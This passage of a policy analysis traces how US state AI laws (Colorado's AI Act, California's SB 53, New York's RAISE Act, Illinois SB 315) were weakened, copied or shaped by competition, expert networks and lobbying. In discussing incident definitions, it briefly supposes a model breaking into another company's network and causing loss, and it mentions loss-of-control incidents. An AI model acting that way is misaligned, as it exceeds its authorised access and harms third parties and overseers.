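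The lawsuit can't have started Colorado's retreat, because Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the act 22 months before xAI sued. The work group's draft, released three weeks before the suit, dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The suit may have strengthened the case for passing a replacement in 2026. But pausing the law also freed legislators from the June 30 deadline, and they passed SB 189 anyway.

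Competition and compliance cost are hard to separate because people often complained about both at once. A useful test is whether a complaint would disappear if every state had the same law. The fear that companies will choose Texas over Colorado would disappear, but the expense of an impact assessment would remain.

The June 2024 letter raises concerns about both compliance and Colorado's disadvantage relative to other states. Its warning of "prohibitively high costs" for local businesses is mainly about compliance, but its signers also promised to avoid burdens unique to Colorado and to consider delaying the act until it matched other states' rules. Polis later supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, according to the Reason Foundation. His support could reflect concern about Colorado's disadvantage, which a moratorium would remove, or a general dislike of AI regulation.

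Other objections had little to do with rival states. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was also concerned about the cost to state and local governments, which can't move to another state. The August 2025 deal failed over liability, which companies would have opposed in any state.

Leaving Colorado would also have brought less relief than the debate implied, because the act covered companies doing business in the state. A Denver startup that moved to Austin would still have had to comply if it kept its Colorado customers. The competitive threat was stronger for companies that could avoid Colorado customers, or for founders choosing where to launch a product.

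The act never took effect, so nobody could observe its effect on employment or investment. The argument over SB 189 still lacks figures on economic effects. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The Chamber wanted businesses to have at least 12 months to comply once the rules were final, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

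Fear of losing business seems to have helped push Colorado to reopen its AI law, while compliance cost and liability better explain which duties disappeared. Colorado also stopped well short of minimal regulation. In the same session it regulated chatbots and health insurers' use of AI, and its revised law, SB 189, is in some ways broader than California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day. California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making and the company meets a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. IAPP notes that Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or assist a decision and has no exclusion for small companies. California gives people stronger rights in some cases, such as by requiring businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

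### Failed copies of Colorado's law

Colorado's model also failed to spread, but it did not originate in Colorado. Rodriguez said a Connecticut bill had influenced his. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, traced the text further back, to Workday's model bill. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut but not in Colorado. After Polis signed the act, the company said it hoped other states would align with the new law.

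Connecticut and Virginia both passed narrower AI laws in 2026 after broader bills failed. Connecticut's 2024 bill failed, reportedly after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, as he did again in 2025. The state's 2026 law left out the broad duties proposed earlier. Virginia's governor vetoed a high-risk AI bill in 2025. The state's 2026 law, HB 797, only directs a commission to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, according to Engine.

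The failure of similar bills in Connecticut and Virginia made Colorado's position harder. If both states had enacted them, companies could have spread the cost of compliance over three states, and Colorado would have looked less unusual. Once no other state had followed Colorado, the promise to seek harmony with other states became a reason for it to weaken its own law.

But the failures are weak evidence of a race to the bottom. A governor may veto a bill for reasons unrelated to rival states, and broad duties create similar opponents in every state. New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in 2026 despite Colorado's retreat. If it becomes law, it will show whether a state with a much larger market can keep duties that Colorado could not.

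### When companies follow one state's rule everywhere

Frankenreiter notes in *Cost-Based California Effects* that the term "California effect" has more than one meaning. David Vogel, the political scientist usually credited with the term, described companies that already had to meet strict rules in one place lobbying for stricter rules elsewhere. Workday's hope that other states would follow Colorado resembles that process. Today the term more often means that companies follow the stricter rules everywhere to save money, even where no law requires it.

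That decision depends on three costs. Let C be the cost of following the rule only in the state that has it, S the extra cost of running separate versions, and E the cost of following the rule everywhere. The company follows the rule everywhere if:

E < C + S

The company stays in the state only if its profits there exceed the cost of the cheaper option. The figures below, in millions of dollars a year, are invented to show how the calculation works.

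| Cost | Safety framework and audit | Age checks |
|---|---|---|
| C: following the rule in one state | 10 | 10 |
| S: running separate versions | 40 | 3 |
| C + S: total for one state | 50 | 13 |
| E: following the rule everywhere | 10 | 100 |
| Cheaper choice | Everywhere | One state |

The framework and audit cost $10 million whether the company applies them in one state or nationwide, because it tests and documents a single model. To avoid following the rule in other states, it would need a second model for customers there. Age checks cost $2 per user, including lost sign-ups. The state has 5 million of the company's 50 million users, so checks would cost $10 million there and $100 million nationwide. Switching them on by location costs only $3 million.

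Whether the company stays also depends on the size of the state's market. If it earned only $8 million a year there, it would do better to leave than to spend $10 million on a framework. But once California requires the framework, a small state can require the same one at almost no extra cost to the company. This gives small states a reason to keep their laws close to California's.

Differences between state laws can push companies the other way, toward a single national version. Suppose 20 states with 60% of the users pass age-check laws that each need a separate version. The checks would cost $60 million and the separate versions another $60 million, so a single $100 million version that met every state's terms would be cheaper. But a single version may not be possible if no state's law is the strictest in every respect. Colorado's decision rules cover more tools than California's, while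 California's require more detail in the first notice, so a company that follows only one state's rules won't satisfy the other's.

### Evidence from privacy law

The best tests of the cost argument come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere. Frankenreiter checked whether others did the same by collecting the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many US services revised their policies, but only a small minority met the EU standard worldwide. Most services that made changes to comply limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

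By contrast, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found in *Filling the Void* that 75% of the companies they compared used the same privacy policy on their US and EU websites, which they consider consistent with the cost of running separate standards. The two findings may be compatible, because one policy can give European users rights that it doesn't give Americans. Frankenreiter's result is therefore the better guide to how companies treat people, while the 75% figure shows that companies prefer to maintain one text.

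A website can vary privacy rights by a user's location, as it can with age checks. The weak effect in privacy law is therefore a reason to doubt that chatbot protections will reach people in other states, but it is less relevant to frontier rules, where the duty concerns the model itself.

So far, companies' behavior under the frontier laws fits the cost argument. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build one compliance program for all three states and to plan incident reports around the strictest deadline. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with all three laws. But Frankenreiter notes that companies may also follow a strict standard to attract customers or improve their image, and AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents.

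### Why counting states can mislead

The number of states with a law is a poor measure of how many people it affects. Three states have adopted frontier laws, but California's alone binds nearly every major developer, and the framework it requires covers models that people use across the country. The companion-chatbot laws in twelve states, by contrast, may protect only the residents of those states.

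The count also exaggerates what later frontier laws add. New York and Illinois regulate mostly the same companies as California, so their laws mainly add another enforcer and some stricter terms, such as the Illinois audit requirement. The strictest large state's requirements are a more useful measure for duties that cover a whole company, while the share of the population covered is more useful for duties that companies can apply only in certain states.

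Some laws contain rules that can differ in how far their effects reach beyond the state. California's Adam's Law requires a company to assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it to children, and the company will probably sell the same chatbot in other states. The law's daily time limits are easier to confine to Californian children.

### Revenue thresholds and local startups

The $500 million revenue threshold in the frontier laws reduces the risk that a state will lose businesses by adopting one. The heaviest duties apply only to a few very large companies, most of which have their headquarters elsewhere. An Illinois legislator can therefore vote for an audit requirement without giving a Chicago startup much reason to leave. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, put duties on ordinary employers and lenders, many of them local.

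Engine objects that rules for the largest models still affect startups that build on those models. A developer could raise prices to cover its compliance costs, or delay a model that smaller companies need. Engine doesn't estimate the effect, but the price increase is likely to be small. The $10 million compliance program in the invented example would equal 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and far less for the leading developers. A startup would pay the higher price wherever it was based, so the increase gives it no reason to leave a state with a frontier law.

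The laws could apply to more companies over time. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Their developers would have at least the basic reporting duties, though the revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the full set of requirements.

California's proposed limits on self-improving AI would be a harder test than SB 53. If they covered only research done in California, a lab could avoid them by moving that work to another state and still sell to Californians.

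### Sandboxes and right-to-compute laws

Some states compete openly for AI companies by offering fewer restrictions. One way is a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product under relaxed requirements for a limited time. Texas adopted one in 2025, and Connecticut included one in its 2026 law alongside new duties on chatbots and frontier developers. Connecticut's law shows that a state can try to attract companies while regulating them. A sandbox is also more useful to companies in a state that has more requirements to relax.

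Right-to-compute laws, which also began in 2025, treat access to computing resources as a protected activity. They signal that a state welcomes data centers and AI development, and they may make it harder for officials to restrict either. But a legislature can usually amend or repeal an ordinary statute, so a company planning a data center that will run for decades can't fully rely on one. Arizona has taken a more administrative approach, creating a House committee on AI and innovation and advancing a measure that would direct agencies to remove rules that hold back AI use.

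It is too early to tell whether companies will move because of either policy, and neither protects a company from the laws of other states. A developer in the Texas sandbox must still publish a safety framework if it is large enough to fall under SB 53 and offers its model to Californians. States can therefore compete over where companies build AI while California still sets conditions for selling it.

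## Whether expert networks carry frontier-safety rules

Legislators may get wording about stolen model weights or a company's internal use of its models from expert networks. Competition may explain why a state weakens a rule, but not where this wording comes from. An expert network is a set of people with recognized knowledge and shared policy ideas who advise several governments. Political scientists call a similar group an epistemic community. Its members may work for universities, think tanks, advocacy groups or government agencies.

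Frontier-safety rules are likely to depend on expert networks more than chatbot rules do. Any legislator can understand a duty to remind children that a chatbot isn't human, and parents, teachers and reporters all have opinions about it. A frontier law has to specify how much computing power brings a model under the law, which kinds of model behavior count as an incident, and what companies must reveal about tests the public never sees. Few legislative staff can answer those questions and few voters follow them, so advisers with workable answers face little competition, and lobbyists benefit from the same lack of attention.

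### "Trust but verify" from report to statute

The idea that the three frontier laws share can be clearly traced through documents. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by three experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should draw on AI companies' knowledge, because they know the most about their own models, while giving outsiders ways to check what the companies claim.

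Bommasani and colleagues based the argument partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies did not fully share their internal work on climate change, so policymakers lacked evidence that the industries already had. AI companies were also secretive. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

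SB 53 began 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, soon after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), matches the bill's clauses to passages of the report and lists further amendments meant to carry out the report's recommendations. *What They Are Saying*, a September press release from Wiener's office, describes the bill as one that "enacts recommendations" of the working group.

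The timing and the citations are good evidence that the report influenced SB 53, but most of the ideas were older. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues themselves noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills with published safety protocols and annual audits. The report probably mattered most because it made some of these ideas acceptable to Newsom, who had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. A panel he chose then supplied an analysis, and he signed SB 53, which was narrower than SB 1047.

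Incident reporting is the clearest case of people carrying an idea from one government to another. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body, recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, and some of the people who wrote that recommendation also worked on the California Report. California's SB 53 then made reporting a legal duty, and New York and Illinois followed.

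Experts also influenced how legislative staff described the problem. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, warned of an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless rules, while waiting may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues, whose draft Bengio reviewed, quoted the passage, and the Assembly committee then quoted it in its analyses of SB 53.

Experts may not have carried the rules on the last step, to New York. The Governor of California (2025) had presented the report as a framework for policymakers across the country, but New York already had its own bill from Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. New York took its final wording from SB 53 during negotiations between Hochul and the sponsors, which Phillips-Robins and Singer describe, and it could have done so without consulting any of the experts behind California's law.

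### Recommendations kept and dropped

Wiener's July amendments to SB 53 followed the report more closely than the law Newsom signed did. The table compares the two versions, using the July analysis and a September one from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Recommendation | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety, security and testing practices | Published protocol and model reports | Published framework and model reports |
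| Have outsiders assess risks | Annual audit from 2030 | Developer describes any use of third parties |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Not included | Not included |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Combine required reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Included | Included, but fewer events count as incidents |
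| Make it easy to update who is covered | Attorney general can change the definition | Department of Technology recommends changes to legislators |
| Disclose how people use models across the economy | Not included | Not included |

According to the September analysis, the late changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. One of these changes helped create the gap that the 2026 incidents exposed. The July text counted as an incident any unauthorized access to model weights, and any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. A model that broke into another company's network and caused a financial loss might have met that definition. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised starting with a narrow set of incidents so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, but they wanted officials to review the definition often and widen it where necessary.

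The revenue threshold is the strongest evidence that later states copied the statute rather than the experts' report. Bommasani and colleagues called general thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. They accepted that a revenue test could suit a law meant to spare startups. The Assembly committee took its first figure, $100 million, from a proposal by the AI company Anthropic, and Wiener later raised it to $500 million. New York and Illinois now use the $500 million figure, which a legislator working from the report alone would have had no reason to choose.

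California dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois enacted one that starts two years earlier than California's would have. The Illinois law keeps the principle of outside checking but leaves out most of the method that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. They wanted many independent researchers to test models, with legal protection against companies that might ban or sue them, and they distinguished this from evaluations by contractors whom a developer hires. An Illinois auditor is such a contractor, although the law limits conflicts of interest. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the audit "relatively modest" and notes that safety benchmarks, which a tougher audit would need, are still contested.

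### People and groups that appear more than once

In November 2026 Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Ziosi and 12 co-authors to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It discusses which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Three of the 13 authors had worked on the California Report. The table shows some of the ties documented in the two reports, the bill analyses and press coverage.

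| Person or group | Role in California in 2025 | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Singer | Lead writer of the California Report | Lead writer of the 2026 guide |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-led the California Report | Co-wrote the guide; now at Anthropic |
| Jason Elliott | Reviewed the draft California Report | Advised on the guide |
| Michael Chen | None documented | Co-wrote the guide; now at California's Office of Emergency Services |
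| Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins | None documented | Co-wrote the guide; now at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder |
| Dean Ball | None documented | Advised on the guide; now at OpenAI |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsored SB 53 | Testified in Illinois; co-sponsors Becker's 2026 bill |
| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 53 | Co-sponsors Becker's 2026 bill |

The job moves came after the work on the guide, so they can't explain what SB 53 contains, but they may affect what happens next. Chen has joined the agency that must work out how to analyze California's incident reports. Cuéllar and Ball have joined companies that the law regulates. Their moves don't show that a company influenced the guide, but legislators who consult Cuéllar or Ball will have to allow for their employers' interests.

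Singer helped write the California Report and then, with Phillips-Robins, described New York's law as adopting the report's approach. Readers can check their comparison against the texts, and law firms reached similar conclusions. Their account of why the approach spread deserves more caution because Singer helped develop it.

Illinois is the best-documented case of one group advising on frontier laws in two states. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, testified for SB 315. He told legislators that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon. Legislators then amended the bill in response to requests from the Secure AI Project, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

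Schweikert credits the four together, so it isn't clear who wrote which clause. At least one improvement may have come from a politician. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. The amendments then specified who could be an auditor. An expert may have drafted that wording, but Curran didn't need technical training to see the problem.

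Encode's role is easier to document in California than in the other two states. Encode has also campaigned on children's use of chatbots, so its influence can't explain why technical rules in particular would spread through experts.

Legislators also have their own network. Connecticut Senator James Maroney led a bipartisan working group on AI with members from dozens of states, and the Future of Privacy Forum convened its meetings. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's AI Act, took part. The group let legislators compare drafts, and it is probably one reason why bills on algorithmic discrimination in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia looked alike. But it could not ensure that the bills became law or stayed in force. Governors blocked the Connecticut and Virginia bills, and Colorado replaced its law.

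### Independent verification organizations

Policy experts have had less success with a second idea, the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that checks whether an AI system meets safety standards, usually under a state license. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted IVOs as an alternative to both conventional regulation and industry self-policing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who reviewed the draft California Report, had earlier developed a similar idea in which private regulators work under government supervision. In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed comparable bodies.

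Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO would compare a company's product with outside standards for preventing injury and property damage. This test is more demanding, but it can only work if good standards exist.

Virginia took up the idea in January 2026. Delegate Cliff Hayes's original version of HB 797 would have let organizations apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for an IVO license, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). A House committee's February 9 version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would still have put the licensing system into state law. By February 24, a Senate committee had a substitute that ordered a study instead, and the legislature passed the study requirement.

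The final act, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), doesn't explain the change, but its questions suggest two reasons. One is that nobody had settled how to measure the risks. The commission must find out whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what safety standards companies already face and how to tell whether safeguards work. The other is cost, since the commission must also estimate the budget effects. BillTrack50 describes a provision that would have let the technology agency accept private donations to run the program. Donations could have helped cover the cost but might also have made the agency dependent on donors with a stake in its decisions.

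Opposition may also have contributed. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, urged delegates to reject what it described as a broad, mandatory verification regime with no clear evidence of a safety benefit. Without a statement from the senators who changed the bill, it is hard to know which of these concerns was decisive.

Fathom (2026) welcomed the law as the first to advance the IVO model and pointed to votes of 84–14 and 40–0. Those votes are weak evidence of support for licensing, because a study costs little and doesn't commit the state to anything. However, the act explicitly requires the commission to learn from other states by examining how they assess whether AI systems follow industry standards. Diffusion researchers usually have to infer this kind of learning. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026, more than a year before the first Illinois audit can begin.

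### Telling advice from interest and lobbying

Ties between experts and legislators may result from legislators' interest in AI safety rather than cause it. Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Newsom convened the working group, and New York and Illinois had frontier bills before the group finished its report. Legislators who already want to regulate AI will look for experts who can help, and experts will spend their time with legislators who are ready to listen. Either would produce many ties even if the advice changed nothing.

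Experts and policymakers can also arrive at similar proposals by reacting to the same events. In a guide published on November 10, Ziosi and colleagues called for better evaluation of models, fuller incident reports and a response to self-improving AI. Eight days later, Newsom's plan covered all three. The guide can hardly have prompted the plan, since Newsom had ordered the work in September. Private conversations could explain the match, but so could the summer's incidents, which made the same weaknesses obvious.

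Citations also don't show whether experts shaped a law, because both sides of a dispute can cite the same report. Anthropic cited the working group when it endorsed SB 53, and business groups quoted the same report's warning about company-size thresholds when they asked for changes, but Wiener kept the threshold.

Funding also makes it harder to separate experts from lobbyists. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations. That rules out one conflict of interest, but donors can have policy goals too. A better test is whether advisers publish their reasoning, change their advice when the evidence changes, and sometimes recommend things their funders would dislike. Bommasani and colleagues did well on the first two criteria. They released a draft, received more than 60 comments, and strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on compute.

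Comparing states would provide stronger evidence. Legislators in at least eight states proposed frontier rules in 2025 and 2026, and three states enacted them. Suppose only those three had close ties to the network. There are 56 ways to pick three states from eight, so this match would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But if seven of the eight had close ties, all three successes would fall among those seven 63% of the time even if ties made no difference. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by studying only California, New York and Illinois, so they also need to study the states where bills failed.

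Party control would still confound the comparison, because Democrats control all three states that enacted frontier laws. Massachusetts is therefore a useful comparison, because Democrats also run it but its frontier bill had not become law when Illinois enacted its own. Michigan's Republican-sponsored bill would help show whether the network reaches legislators who are less likely to agree with it. For each bill, researchers would need to know whether the sponsor met the experts before or after deciding to write it.

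The wording of the bills can also help show where their rules came from. The $500 million threshold would point to SB 53 or one of its copies, while a clause protecting outside researchers who test models would point to the California Report or the people behind it. If sponsors with ties to the network included the researcher clause and other sponsors did not, that would be stronger evidence that the experts carried the rules themselves.

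## How lobbying changes the content of AI laws

Experts can supply the wording of a safety rule, but companies, trade groups and advocates then bargain, mostly in private, over whether it stays in the bill. Outsiders can still compare the text before and after a negotiation and check whether each change matches what the groups had asked for. A match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because a governor may have wanted it anyway. The evidence is better when participants say what they asked for.

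California, New York and Illinois are useful to compare because some of the same groups lobbied in all three states. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed each state's frontier AI bill, but all three became law. California and New York dropped some of their bills' most expensive requirements, while Illinois kept its audit requirement.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required developers to prevent catastrophes as well as describe their precautions. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The comparison below draws on the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis and reporting by the San Francisco Public Press.

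| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the company's own published framework |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down the whole system, in place before training | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Independent auditor | Describe any use of third parties |
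| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies |
| Redacted documents | Attorney general can ask for the full text | No power to see what the company redacted |
| Computing providers | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computing, or 30% for a repeat violation, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

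SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plan, computing threshold and proposal for a public computing cluster. It dropped the provisions that would have let the state judge a model or make a company pay heavily for harm. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, SB 1047's penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. New York's legislature later put the same two figures into RAISE.

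Legislators weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. In August 2024 they adopted several changes that Anthropic had recommended, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The attorney general would no longer be able to sue for negligence before a catastrophe, and companies would no longer have to submit safety reports under penalty of perjury. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model would not count as a developer.

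Most of the industry still opposed the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

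The reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 explain little of what changed afterwards. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. SB 53 has both features and adds a revenue threshold that narrows its coverage further. Newsom also wrote that bad actors should face severe consequences, yet the law he signed has much lower penalties than SB 1047. Only his complaint about missing evidence led to a visible response, the expert report. This mismatch makes it more likely that the cost to industry mattered to him, and his message began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the experts' emphasis on disclosure also pointed toward a lighter bill.

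Most of the lost duties were never in any version of SB 53. The governor had just rejected liability, a release ban and a new state board, and Wiener left them out of his next bill. Lobbying against one bill can therefore shape its successor before anyone lobbies on the new text. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents had warned about liability in 2024 but complained in 2025 about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. They mostly raised these points in Wiener's office rather than in public.

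The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward, weakened SB 53 on August 29, 2025, and legislators had made dozens more edits by September 5. These changes removed an audit requirement that legislators had added earlier and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. One 2025 amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

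It is hard to find out who asked for which edit. Wiener's spokesperson said the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help and later endorsed the bill, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. But Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual changes. When the San Francisco Public Press requested records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

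The bill's whistleblower protections offer the best-documented link between a request from companies and a deletion. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. The last amendment then limited the protections to employees with safety roles. Gandhi defended this as a balance, while other early supporters, including the whistleblower group The Signals Network, regretted it.

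OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to count a company's commitments under the European Union's code of practice, and its testing agreements with a federal agency, toward compliance. The three enacted frontier laws let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but not by following the EU code.

### Hochul's rewrite of RAISE

In New York, the governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. The main negotiation over the RAISE Act therefore came after the legislature passed it, and lobbyists concentrated on Governor Hochul.

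NetChoice, a technology trade group, and Chamber of Progress asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its Google ads on RAISE appeared more than 6 million times. Labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favor. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the lead sponsor, said he had shown the affected companies two early drafts. Some gave detailed comments, and others who gave none later spent money to defeat the bill.

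In December 2025 Hochul proposed to delete the entire text and replace it with California's. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, described the proposal from the accounts of two anonymous people who had read it and disliked it. It dropped:

- the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk
- the threshold based on spending on computing, which would have covered labs with little revenue
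- the duty to report incidents that raise the risk of harm before any harm occurs
- fines higher than California's
- rules for companies that train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which were meant to cover China's DeepSeek

Governor Kathy Hochul's office told Axios that New York's approach should be a model for the nation (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

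New York legislators won back some of what they had lost in Governor Hochul's draft. The final deal restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a state office with broader authority than California's, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies must also describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while Hochul's draft would have required them only to describe how they "approach" risks. The bill's sponsors failed to recover the release ban or the spending threshold.

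It is unclear when even the restored 72-hour deadline starts. City & State New York reports that it starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. According to Hochul's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, it starts once the company has determined that an incident occurred. The memo's wording would give a company that investigates slowly more time to report.

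Sources also conflict on whether Hochul removed an audit requirement from RAISE. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The California Assembly's analysis also lists an audit in RAISE, but it cites an earlier version of the bill. Neither Lapowsky nor City & State New York includes an audit among the provisions that Hochul cut. Legislators therefore probably dropped the requirement before the June vote, so its removal is poor evidence of pressure on the governor.

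There is better evidence that companies asked for the switch to California's text. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, claimed particular success in shaping both the California and New York laws through the states' governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of OpenAI, also says the company weakened RAISE by lobbying Hochul. Their agreement supports the claim that OpenAI had influence, although a lobbyist and a critic can both have reasons to exaggerate it. Newsom's spokesperson denied that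 any one group had shaped the governor's decisions.

Lobbying is only a partial explanation. The trade groups that wanted a veto did not get one. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's proposal went further than a local industry group had wanted. She made it in the week that President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, when a text that another state had already enacted may have looked safer.

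### How the Illinois audit survived

In Illinois, trade groups concentrated on the bill's audit requirement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said the state had no standards or qualified evaluators for such audits, according to the law firm Akerman. It urged legislators to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which had ordered studies of independent verification instead. Opponents can therefore also use other states as models, by pointing to the weakest version of an idea. TechNet feared that auditors would have to make subjective judgments, and Chamber of Progress sent legislators a letter on the morning of the House vote. NetChoice also opposed the bill.

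Schweikert reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audit an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection was weak because the text requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied that growing AI companies would pass that figure sooner than legislators expected. He also complained that the audit broke a principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of frontier laws. This second complaint suggests that some industry groups had accepted the California text as a settlement and saw any stricter version as a breach.

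OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the Illinois bill. After it became law, OpenAI praised the audit requirement in a Daily Herald op-ed as more significant than the disclosure duties. Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to match the other two states and leave audits out.

In May 2026, legislators adopted amendments that met some of the objections but kept the duty. The amendments postponed it from 2027 to 2028, set qualifications for auditors, protected confidential information and made clear that the act created no civil liability. Requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and others shaped the changes. The House then passed the bill 110–0.

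| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI sought credit for EU and federal commitments | OpenAI sought alignment with California | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| Trade groups | Chamber of Progress opposed; CalChamber opposed unless amended | NetChoice and Chamber of Progress sought a veto | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed |
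| Safety advocates | Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored it | Hinton and other AI experts supported it | Secure AI Project supported it and sought amendments |
| Removed or delayed | Audit, higher fines, wider whistleblower cover | Release ban, spending threshold, higher fines | Start of audit moved to 2028 |
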